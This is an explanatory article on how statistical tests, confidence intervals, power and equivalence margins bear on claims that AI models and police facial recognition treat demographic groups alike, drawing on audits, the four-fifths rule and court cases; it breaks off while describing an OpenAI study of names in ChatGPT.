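# Equivalence testing and practical significance in claims that AI models treat groups alike

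## What a claim of equal treatment says, and the statistics it rests on

Developers, auditors and academic researchers test whether AI systems treat people alike regardless of characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, accent or political party. Many of these evaluations end in a parity claim, a statement that a model treats two or more groups alike on some stated measure. The claim usually rests on a statistical test and often takes the form "no significant difference between groups". Anyone deciding whether to use the model needs to know whether that wording means the model treats the groups alike.

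In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave four large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, six accounts of patients in acute pain. They varied only the patient's race and sex, and recorded how the model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and whether it recommended a strong opioid. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, neither outcome differed significantly between a White man and any other patient. For the pain ratings, this is good evidence that the models rated patients' pain alike, since the largest average gap was about a tenth of a point and the data rule out a gap of a full point. The evidence is weaker for the opioid decisions, which Young and Matthews themselves describe as "no detected difference, not proof of none". One model, Google's gemma3, recommended strong opioids 10 percentage points less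 often for Black women than for White men. This difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 23 points less often to 3 points more often.

### What evaluators compare

The disparity is the gap between groups on the chosen measure. In hiring or lending, the measure is typically a selection rate, the share of applicants the model picks. For a system that answers questions, it may be an error rate, and for a system that grades or triages people, it may be an average score. Safety evaluations often use the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines. The groups can also be subjects that users ask about, such as governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports no significant differences between permissive and repressive governments in how often models refused to give an opinion on them.

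Some measures are less direct. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) had three models answer library patrons' emails, then trained classifiers to guess each patron's sex or ethnicity from the wording of the reply. When the classifiers did no better than chance, the researchers concluded that the model showed no detectable differentiation. They note that replies with indistinguishable wording could still differ in factual accuracy or in the relevance of the resources they recommend.

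A parity claim applies only to the measure it is based on. Demographic parity means that selection rates are equal across groups, and equalized odds means that error rates are equal. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn software toolkit, lists "statistical parity" and "group fairness" among the other names for demographic parity. These measures can conflict. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, several such measures cannot all show parity except under narrow conditions.

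### Differences and ratios

An evaluator can express the same disparity as a difference or a ratio. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines both for any number of groups. The difference is the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's, and the ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest. The groups' rates are equal when the difference is 0 or the ratio is 1.

The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can rank the same gaps differently. The best-known ratio comes from US employment law, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favored group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a model selects 10% of one group and 7% of another, the difference is only 3 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.70, which fails the rule. Selection rates of 90% and 75% differ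 by 15 points but pass, with a ratio of 0.83.

Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), an audit of voice models, reports that gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. The ratio of the accuracies is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the error rates are 6.2% and 11.9%, so the Mandarin-accented speakers got a wrong answer nearly twice as often. The difference between the groups is 5.7 percentage points for both accuracies and error rates.

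The difference is still not the better measure in general. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that a difference ignores the base level, so a gap of 2 points counts the same whether the rates are around 50% or around 3%. The paper also warns that ratios can overstate disparities when rates are close to zero. If a model refuses 0.1% of one group's requests and 0.4% of another's, the second group is refused four times as often, which is three more refusals per thousand requests. Whether that disparity is large depends on how much a refusal harms the person who gets one. Readers cannot judge how large a disparity is if a parity claim omits the underlying rates.

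### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Any disparity is measured on a limited number of cases, and other cases would have given a somewhat different figure. Language models add more variation because they usually choose their words partly at random. When Young and Matthews sent gemma3 the same prompt with a new random seed (the number that sets the random choices), its decision on strong opioids differed between the two answers in about 18% of pairs.

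The standard error puts a number on this. It is roughly the typical distance between the disparity that a study measures and the true one, meaning the disparity that the same procedure would show with unlimited cases. Take an invented example: a model screens 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and selects 30% of the men and 28% of the women. The measured disparity is 2 percentage points. For two separate groups, with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

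√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which here comes to about 2.0 points, as large as the disparity itself. Because the group sizes sit under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many applications.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured figure. In the example it runs from −2 to +6 points, where a negative number means that the model favors women. The "95%" describes the method. If many studies computed intervals this way, and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true disparity. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this does not mean this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. They also warn against judging an interval by whether it contains zero. An interval from −5 to 10 contains zero, but it is more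 precise than one from 5 to 40 because it is less than half as wide (15 units against 35).

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The usual significance test checks the data against an assumption called the null hypothesis. In a difference test, the null hypothesis is that the true disparity is zero. The p-value is the probability of measuring a disparity at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With the standard methods, this happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

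In the hiring example the p-value is about 0.32, so the difference is not significant. This doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, because the data fit a true disparity of 4 points in favor of men as well as they fit no disparity. The measured 2 points lie exactly halfway between 0 and 4, so testing either value gives a p-value of about 0.32. If the study had covered 10,000 applications per group and found the same 30% and 28%, the standard error would fall to 0.64 points, the interval would run from +0.7 to +3.3, and the p-value would be about 0.002. The same measured disparity would then be significant, only because the study had more data.

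The calculation of a p-value assumes zero disparity, so a p-value of 0.32 does not mean there is a 32% chance that the model treats the groups alike. No amount of data can establish a disparity of exactly zero. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that even data from every person in the world would leave some random variation around the true value.

These mistakes are common even among people with training. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz et al., 2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed their own non-significant findings. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles took a non-significant finding to mean that there was no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,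 and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson et al., 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants, including some statisticians and teachers of research methods. Misreadings were widespread in all groups. Confidence intervals reduced some of them, but error rates remained high.

### Two kinds of error, and power

A difference test can indicate a disparity when the true disparity is zero (a type I error) or miss a disparity that exists (a type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits type I errors to 5% of the cases in which there is no disparity, but it does not limit type II errors. A parity claim has more need of a limit on type II errors, because a missed disparity is the mistake that a patient or job applicant has most reason to fear.

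Power is the probability that a study will detect a disparity of a given size if it exists, or one minus the probability of a type II error. With 1,000 applications per group and true selection rates of 30% and 28%, the power is about 17%, so about five in six such studies would show no significant difference. With 10,000 per group, the power rises to about 88%.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true disparity that a study would detect with a stated probability, called its power and usually set at 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. For the smaller hiring study, it is 5.7 percentage points. Young and Matthews report it for their first study, where it ranges from 4 to 14 percentage points for the strong-opioid decision, depending on the model and on how the prompt signaled race and sex.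 Even these figures treat the pairs of answers as independent observations, although they come from only six cases. Greenland and colleagues consider power useful for planning a study but a poor guide to interpreting its results. Once the data are in, the confidence interval shows directly which disparities remain plausible.

### Significant, and large enough to matter

None of this settles how big a disparity has to be before anyone should care. Suppose that an evaluator decides, before seeing any data, that a disparity of less than 2 percentage points in either direction will count as alike. That figure is the margin (2 is an arbitrary choice here). Four studies might then produce these 95% intervals:

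| Interval for the disparity, in percentage points | Difference test | Against a margin of 2 points | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to +0.9 | Not significant | Wholly within | Any disparity is too small to matter |
| +0.2 to +1.6 | Significant | Wholly within | There is a disparity, and it is too small to matter |
| −1 to +5 | Not significant | Partly within, partly outside | Inconclusive |
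| +3 to +7 | Significant | Wholly outside | There is a disparity, and it is large enough to matter |

A difference test checks whether a disparity is distinguishable from zero, not whether it is large enough to matter (its practical significance). The test classes the intervals from −0.5 to +0.9 and from −1 to +5 as non-significant, although the first excludes every disparity that matters and the second includes one of 5 points. It classes the interval from +0.2 to +1.6 as significant, although for practical purposes that result agrees with the one from −0.5 to +0.9. The non-significant interval from −1 to +5 is centered on a larger disparity (2 points) than the significant interval (0.9 points).

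All four patterns occur in real audits. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews used a margin of 1 point on the 10-point scale. When only a name signaled the patient's identity, the largest gap for the model qwen3 was 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.02, which is not significant and well within the margin. In a second, larger study, they found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23, which is significant but still far within the margin. The interval for gemma3's opioid result runs from −23 to +3 points against a margin of 10, so that result is inconclusive. The accent gap of 5.7 points in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* is uncertain by at most 1.1 points either way, so it would be both significant and outside a margin of 2.

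A confidence interval can also exclude zero but contain the margin. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for unfavorable outcomes such as a layoff or an eviction. Across 23,991 decisions, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time and the woman 48.7%. If the decisions are treated as independent, the interval for this 2.6-point gap runs from about 1.3 to 3.9. Rozado reports the gap as statistically significant and calls the effect "mostly inconsequential". With a margin of 2 points, the data would show that the disparity is real but not whether it is negligible. Rozado's description would hold with a margin of 5 points.

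### Four views of what justifies the claim

Researchers differ on what an evaluator must show before saying that a model treats groups alike. Under the first view, a finding of no significant difference is enough, at least as what Wang and colleagues call a "first screen". Under the second, the evaluator may disregard a statistically significant disparity if it is small, as Rozado does with the gap in unfavorable outcomes. Under the third, the evaluator must run an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, set out this view for science in general. Under the fourth, the evaluator should report the size of the disparity and its uncertainty without declaring a pass or a fail, which fits Greenland and colleagues'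 position that estimates matter far more for sound judgment than a division into "significant" and "non-significant".

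## First view: finding no significant difference is enough

On the first view, whoever alleges that a model is biased has to produce the evidence. If a competent test finds no disparity beyond what chance could explain, the allegation fails, and the developer may say that the model treats the groups alike. Defenders can add that nearly every system would fail the obvious alternative, a requirement of exact equality, because two groups almost never get identical scores, even from an unbiased system.

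The 5% convention also has merit as a public rule. A vendor or campaigners can sway an evaluator's judgment of whether a gap of 4 points is "small", but a p-value of 0.03 counts as significant regardless of who funds the evaluation. The rule also doesn't always favor developers. About one comparison in twenty will be significant for a system with no bias, so an evaluator who checks many groups without correcting for multiple comparisons will raise some false alarms.

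British police facial recognition is a good example of this rule in use, because a government laboratory has written the rule down and police forces have relied on the results.

### How the National Physical Laboratory applies the rule

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software scores each comparison for similarity and raises an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. The true recognition rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that lead to a correct alert. The false alert rate is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that lead to an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

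The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested two such systems for British police. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, gives three ways for a system to count as equitable: performance does not vary between groups, the variation is not statistically significant, or the variation is inconsequential in operation. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) requires any statistically significant variation to be inconsequential for the people affected. Under both wordings, the evaluator considers how much a disparity matters only if it is statistically significant, so a non-significant disparity of any size passes.

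NPL does not require exact equality because, as defenders of this view also argue, small deviations will appear even when the true rates are equal. It therefore concludes that outcomes should be "broadly equivalent". But neither evaluation includes a limit on how far apart two groups' rates can be and still count as broadly equivalent.

### Seven false alerts

The Corsight test used 401 recruits, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022 they walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. NPL later replayed the video through Corsight's software against about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a recruit was false. The table gives the results at four thresholds. The numbers of alerts on Black recruits are calculated from the published rates and the number of passes Black recruits made, about 1,110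 of roughly 4,000.

| Threshold | False alerts | Recruits who triggered them | Alerts on Black recruits | False alert rate, Black | False alert rate, White | Variation significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.18% | 0.00% | No |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0.54% | 0.00% | No (p = 0.24) |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 19 | 1.71% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 39 | 3.52% | 0.12% | Yes |

At a threshold of 40, the rates were 6.98% for Black recruits and 0.30% for White recruits, with a p-value below 0.001. NPL judged the system equitable at 55, the setting Essex Police uses, but inequitable at 50 for a watchlist of 18,000.

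Black recruits made up 28% of the group and received at least four-fifths of the false alerts in every row. Their share was about the same at 55 (six of seven) as at 50 (19 of 21); only the number of alerts changed. NPL acknowledges beside its result that the number of alerts "is too low to reveal demographic variation", but still counts the result as a pass.

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland named this mistake in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". They discussed clinical trials that researchers had called "negative", often only because the trials had enrolled too few patients to show a difference.

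The seven alerts don't prove bias either. The published rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them, and Mansfield notes that a few people are often unusually prone to false matches. Without her, there would have been two false alerts, one on a Black man and one on an Asian man. The data at 55 are inconclusive on their own, but they should be considered together with the data at 50. Both thresholds are cut-offs on the same scale of scores from the same software, and all seven alerts at 55 are also among the 21 at 50, so a strong pattern just below 55 is evidence about what happens just above it.

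The low rate of false alerts expected with a short watchlist is a far better reason for accepting the system than a p-value of 0.24. False alerts fall roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist. NPL observed the highest rate among Black women, 0.83% at threshold 55. With a list of 18,000, that becomes about 1 in 1,200 passes, which is barely inside the College of Policing's guideline of fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the standard error is as large as the estimate. With a list of 1,800, it becomes about 1 in 12,000. Essex's lists average 2,000 people, according to the force's own review of the technology, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). NPL made this calculation at threshold 50, where the system failed with the longer list and passed with the shorter one. Its criterion didn't require the calculation at 55, because the variation had already passed as non-significant.

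### The gap in correct recognition

When the recruits were on the watchlist, the software recognized them on 89% of passes at threshold 55. The rate was highest for Black men, at 94.3% (standard error 1.4), and lowest for White men, at 86.5% (standard error 2.1). The gap is 7.8 percentage points, and its rough 95% interval is

7.8 ± 1.96 × √(1.4² + 2.1²)

or about 3 to 13 points. That interval excludes zero, yet NPL reports the variation across the six combinations of ethnicity and gender as non-significant, with a p-value of 0.15.

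This is largely because the interval makes the gap look more convincing than it is. It compares the highest and lowest of six groups, a pair picked from 15 possible pairs after seeing the data. The largest of 15 gaps will usually look impressive even if all six true rates are the same. NPL's overall test avoids that problem because it checks for any difference among all six groups at once.

The overall test, an analysis of variance, also has a weakness. In its ordinary form, it assumes that individual results are equally spread out in every group, but Black men's results varied about half as much as White men's. A recalculation from the published means, standard errors and group sizes gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the ordinary form, close to NPL's figure. Welch's version, which drops the assumption of equal spread, gives about 0.02. NPL used Welch's method to compare two groups. If it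 had also done so for all six, the variation in correct recognition would have been significant, and NPL would have had to consider whether it was inconsequential. The 5% threshold is hard to manipulate, but the result can still depend on which test the evaluator chooses.

Statistical significance also depends on the threshold, even when the gap between two groups stays the same. For men and women together, the recognition rate at a threshold of 55 was 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for White recruits. At 40, the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%. The gap was 3.2 points at both thresholds, but the variation by ethnicity was significant at 40 (p = 0.043) and not at 55 (p = 0.23), because results vary less when nearly everyone is recognized.

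Some of the gap may be due to the day of testing rather than to faces. Recognition was best at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, at 93.3%, and more of the Black recruits attended that day than on any other day. NPL says this contributed to the variation between groups. Adjusting for the day could therefore shrink the gap.

### The Cambridge test in Chelmsford

University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's facial recognition system in February 2025. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system, at threshold 55, correctly identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants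 significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups.

Whether a higher rate of correct recognition is a disadvantage depends on who is being identified, and a missing person may welcome it. Matt Bland, a criminologist who co-wrote the study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, which he thought needed further investigation.

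Essex Police paused its deployments. *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's public summary of the testing, presents the pause as a response to the Cambridge findings. Jennings also links it to three false alerts in nine days, and dates it to 26 August 2025, the day of the third alert. The force asked its supplier to improve the algorithm, took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, and decided to keep the setting at 55. It now tells the public that the system has settings at which it works "with no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups".

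The force's account of false alerts leaves out most of the two studies' caveats. The Cambridge test produced six false identifications, four of them of Black people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that Black subjects accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, that the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone, and that the finding was suggestive rather than conclusive. If every observation had carried the same risk, there would have been about a 3% chance that four or more of the six involved Black subjects. Jennings summarizes the result as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the police's national summary of the NPL test, more carefully reports only that the observed differences were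 not statistically significant.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Stevens (2026), in *Police force stops using facial recognition tech*, reports the force as saying that it commissioned two studies and that the second suggested no bias. These results need not mean that one study found bias and the other found none, because "significant" and "not significant" are not opposite findings. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained why in a 2006 article in *The American Statistician*, "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant". In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first effect is clearly significant and the second is far from significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so the two studies are quite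 compatible.

The same check for the Essex system compares the gaps in correct recognition between Black and White subjects:

| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 401 | 188 |
| Setting | Video from London and Cardiff, 2022 | Live cameras in Chelmsford, 2025 |
| Correct recognition overall | 89% | 51% |
| Gap, Black minus White | 3 points | About 10 points |
| Rough 95% interval | −1 to +7 | Somewhere within 0 to 20 |

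The 10-point gap comes from Jennings, who writes that for every 100 Black and 100 White subjects passing the camera, the system would correctly identify 10 more of the Black subjects. The interval for that figure is the widest possible. If the gap was significant, its interval excludes zero, so a symmetrical interval around 10 can't extend past 20.

A true gap of 5 points would fit both studies. Their estimates differ by about 7 points, which would be significant only if the Cambridge standard error were below about 2.8 points. That is close to the standard error that 2,251 fully independent observations would give, but the Cambridge observations came from 188 people who each walked past many times, so the real standard error is probably larger. These numbers therefore give no good evidence that the studies disagree.

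The press figures make the Cambridge gap look bigger. Stevens reports that the system was 31% more likely to identify Black people than White people. Combined with the overall rate of 50.7%, that implies identification rates of roughly 60% for Black people and 46% for White people, a gap of 14 points. The Cambridge and NPL estimates of the gap would then be 11 points apart, and whether they conflict would depend on the exact Cambridge interval. But both tests missed White subjects about a third more often than Black subjects. The miss rates were 54% and 40% in the Cambridge test, on the press figures, and 12.4% and 9.2% in NPL's. Much of the apparent conflict in percentage points may come from the Cambridge test being harder for everyone.

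It is also unclear whether both teams tested the same software. NPL says it tested Apollo 4, but the force's documents give no version for the Cambridge test, and the force treats both as tests of its algorithm. Jennings reports that NPL did its testing in May 2025 and that the supplier changed the algorithm after the Cambridge report to reduce the disparity. The version now in use may therefore be one that neither team tested.

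Essex's independent data ethics committee gave the force better advice than it could have drawn from either p-value. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee told the force not to ignore either study, and to bring NPL and the Cambridge researchers together to work out why their results differed.

### The earlier test of NEC's system

NPL's 2023 evaluation covered NeoFace, the NEC face recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The evaluation used the same street video and almost the same recruits. At the default threshold of 0.60, NeoFace correctly recognized Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 0.051, so Mansfield recorded no significant difference and judged the system's correct recognition equitable across gender and ethnicity. The confidence interval for the 7-point gap runs from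 about zero to 14 points.

Mansfield also compared age groups. The rate was 84% for recruits aged 20 or under and 90% for older ones, with a p-value of 0.037. The evaluation thus reports a gap of 6 points as a real difference and clears a gap of 7. The result for Black women was more uncertain because there were only 60 of them. A small group is harder to measure, so under this rule a disparity that affects it is easier to miss. (Mansfield attributes the age gap partly to crowding, since most of the youngest recruits came on the busiest day and shorter people were hidden from the camera.)

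The pattern for false alerts resembles Corsight's. With a watchlist of 178,000 and a threshold of 0.56, 33 recruits triggered false alerts. Of these, 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, a significant imbalance. At 0.60, seven recruits triggered false alerts, four Asian and three Black, and Mansfield found no significant imbalance. But White recruits made 45% of the passes, so if everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%. This comparison was chosen after the result was known, which weakens it somewhat, but it still gives some reason to doubt that the risk was equal.

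The Metropolitan Police has relied on this evaluation to say that its system is not biased at the settings it uses. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who co-wrote an independent study of the force's early trials, objected that the sample was too small to support the claim. The counts support his objection at a threshold of 0.60, where the conclusion about false alerts depends on seven people. The force's strongest evidence is at 0.64, where the system produced no false alerts in about 4,000 passes, although groups could still have low false alert rates that differ. The evaluation supports the claim that false alerts are rare at high thresholds. That may well be what matters most to someone walking past the camera, but it is a claim about how often the system errs, not about whether it treats groups equally.

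People can also use a result for one system to support a claim about another. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police had planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to achieve equitable false alert rates. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, while Essex uses Corsight's.

A system can fail under this rule as well as pass. In December 2025 the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm, supplied by the German company Cognitec, that police used to search the Police National Database for faces from still images. The Home Office said that testing of its replacement, from the French company Idemia, had found no statistically significant bias. The finding against Cognitec's algorithm is informative on its own, because a significant result shows that there were enough data to detect a disparity. Readers can't judge the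 statement about Idemia's algorithm without knowing how many false matches it was based on and what range of disparities is consistent with those matches.

### Less data makes a pass easier

Under NPL's criterion, the easiest way to pass is to test fewer people. At threshold 40, Corsight's software gave false alerts on Black recruits 23 times as often as on White recruits, and with 401 recruits the evidence of a disparity was overwhelming. With 45 recruits and the same rates, the standard error would have been three times as large, the p-value would have been about 0.13, and the software would have passed. NPL chose its sample size with statistical power in mind and used a watchlist about 90 times longer than Essex's so that disparities would show up, but its criterion doesn't require other evaluators to do the same.

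The argument about burden of proof is also weaker here, because it suits disputes in which one side makes an accusation and the other has no duty to investigate. British police forces must investigate under the public sector equality duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached that duty because it had never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. A force with this duty needs evidence that a disparity is absent or tolerably small, which an inconclusive test doesn't provide.

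Defenders can reasonably reply that the difference test should be kept as a first screen, and that a non-significant result should count only when the study was large enough to find a disparity worth worrying about. Based on NPL's published standard errors, the minimum detectable effect for correct recognition of Black and White recruits at threshold 55 was about 6 percentage points, so the test could be expected to catch a gap of 10 points and would probably miss one of 3. Requiring a large enough study would prevent anyone from using a tiny one to clear a system. Defenders would also have to say how large a disparity is worth worrying about, which is the judgment that the 5% rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

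## Second view: a difference that is detected but small can be disregarded

On the second view, the evaluator makes that judgment openly. After a test detects a disparity, the evaluator considers its size, and the model can still count as even-handed if the disparity is small enough.

This view is most convincing when datasets are very large. Suppose a screening model selects 30% of men and 29.9% of women. With about 1.6 million applications per group, that gap is statistically significant, and with 10 million per group the p-value is about one in a million, but the gap is still only one applicant in a thousand. True disparities are hardly ever exactly zero, so a model tested on enough records will nearly always fail a difference test, and the developers who test most thoroughly will fail first. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT responds to users with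 different names, notes that with so many prompts, even gaps of less than 1% may be statistically significant.

If statistical significance can't separate the gaps that matter from those that don't, we have to judge them by size, which requires a threshold for "small". US employment law has had a numerical threshold since the 1970s.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* describes as the commission's longstanding framework for evaluating employment tests. California's fair employment agency had already put the 80% figure in its own guidelines in 1972. Under the federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral works against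 one group. That evidence doesn't prove discrimination, but the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job.

Two invented cases, each with 1,000 applicants per group, show how the arithmetic behaves:

| | 50% against 40% | 2% against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Four-fifths rule | Just passes | Fails |
| Gap | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
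| Fewer people selected from the lower group | 100 | 10 |
| p-value of a difference test | Below 0.001 | About 0.07 |

The lower group loses 100 jobs under the tool that passes the rule and ten under the tool that fails it. The difference test gives the opposite result for both tools. Neither method is wrong, since a woman whose chance is half a man's has a real complaint even if few people of either sex get the job. But an evaluator who calls a disparity "small" has to say which scale they are using.

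Under the Guidelines, a difference can count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.80, if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger difference can be excused if it is based on small numbers. In 1979 the agencies published examples of both. If an arrest-record check disqualified 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others, the pass rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies said they would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures came from a very large sample. In the other example, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies thought four hires were too few to support any finding.

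A small disparity can also grow across successive filters. When applicants must pass three automated filters, each with a ratio of 0.90, the overall ratio is about 0.73 if the disparities multiply. A vendor that tested only its own filter would find that it passes. Partly for this reason, the Guidelines start with the whole selection process.

### How courts have treated small gaps

US courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a statistically significant gap is also large. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), a case about a police promotion exam, the Second Circuit discounted a significant difference in pass rates partly because it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. That reasoning mixes the size of the gap with the amount of data, since the fragility of a p-value depends on both.

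The First Circuit disagreed in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), holding that the plaintiffs didn't have to show practical significance. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against about 0.3% of White ones. The city argued that a gap of one percentage point was too small to matter in practice. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, so the four-fifths rule would not have flagged the test, but Black officers and cadets were more than four times as likely to test positive, and a positive test could end a career. The court saw no workable definition of practical significance. It also thought other parts of the law already filtered out trivial claims, since plaintiffs need a statistically significant result and the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. The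 court sent the case back for a decision on that defense.

This is a strong objection to the second view, because a judge who can call a gap "small" without defining the word can excuse almost any gap. In *Jones*, the gap looked negligible or serious depending on which outcome one counted. But the court's answer works less well for an AI audit, because a lawsuit has later stages in which the employer can justify the practice, while an audit usually ends with the statistics. If the auditor doesn't consider the size of the gap then, it may never be considered.

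New York City avoids the problem by setting no pass mark. Under Local Law 144, in force since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year, and must publish a summary of the results. The summary gives the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 complies with the law by publishing that figure, although the figure may be useful evidence for a plaintiff. The law doesn't require a confidence interval, and auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

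### The federal retreat in 2026

The federal agencies that made the four-fifths rule famous are now moving away from disparate impact, the doctrine behind it, which holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended them. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office thinks the law reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are related to the job. On that reading, the size of a disparity matters mainly as evidence of intent.

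The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could still apply the Guidelines after the change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The commission has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, although the law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must keep filing them until there is a final rule. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes a similar step for schools in July.

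Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, is still in force. The EEOC's own regulatory statement says that the law lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was always guidance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, so rejected applicants can still sue. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying these provisions to AI screening tools, argues that they remain one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI screening. The EEOC also can't rescind Local Law 144, a city law with its own definition of the impact ratio.

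### Names in ChatGPT

The rules on hiring deal with decisions an institution makes about someone. OpenAI researchers studied how a chatbot treats the person using it, and presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and names often suggest a gender or an ethnicity. The researchers had the model answer the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the answers.

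They did this with millions of real requests. To protect privacy, they used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to compare the answers instead of reading the requests themselves. They gave it both answers without saying which name had produced which, and it judged whether the difference would reflect a harmful stereotype. The analysis covered six models and 66 kinds of task, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

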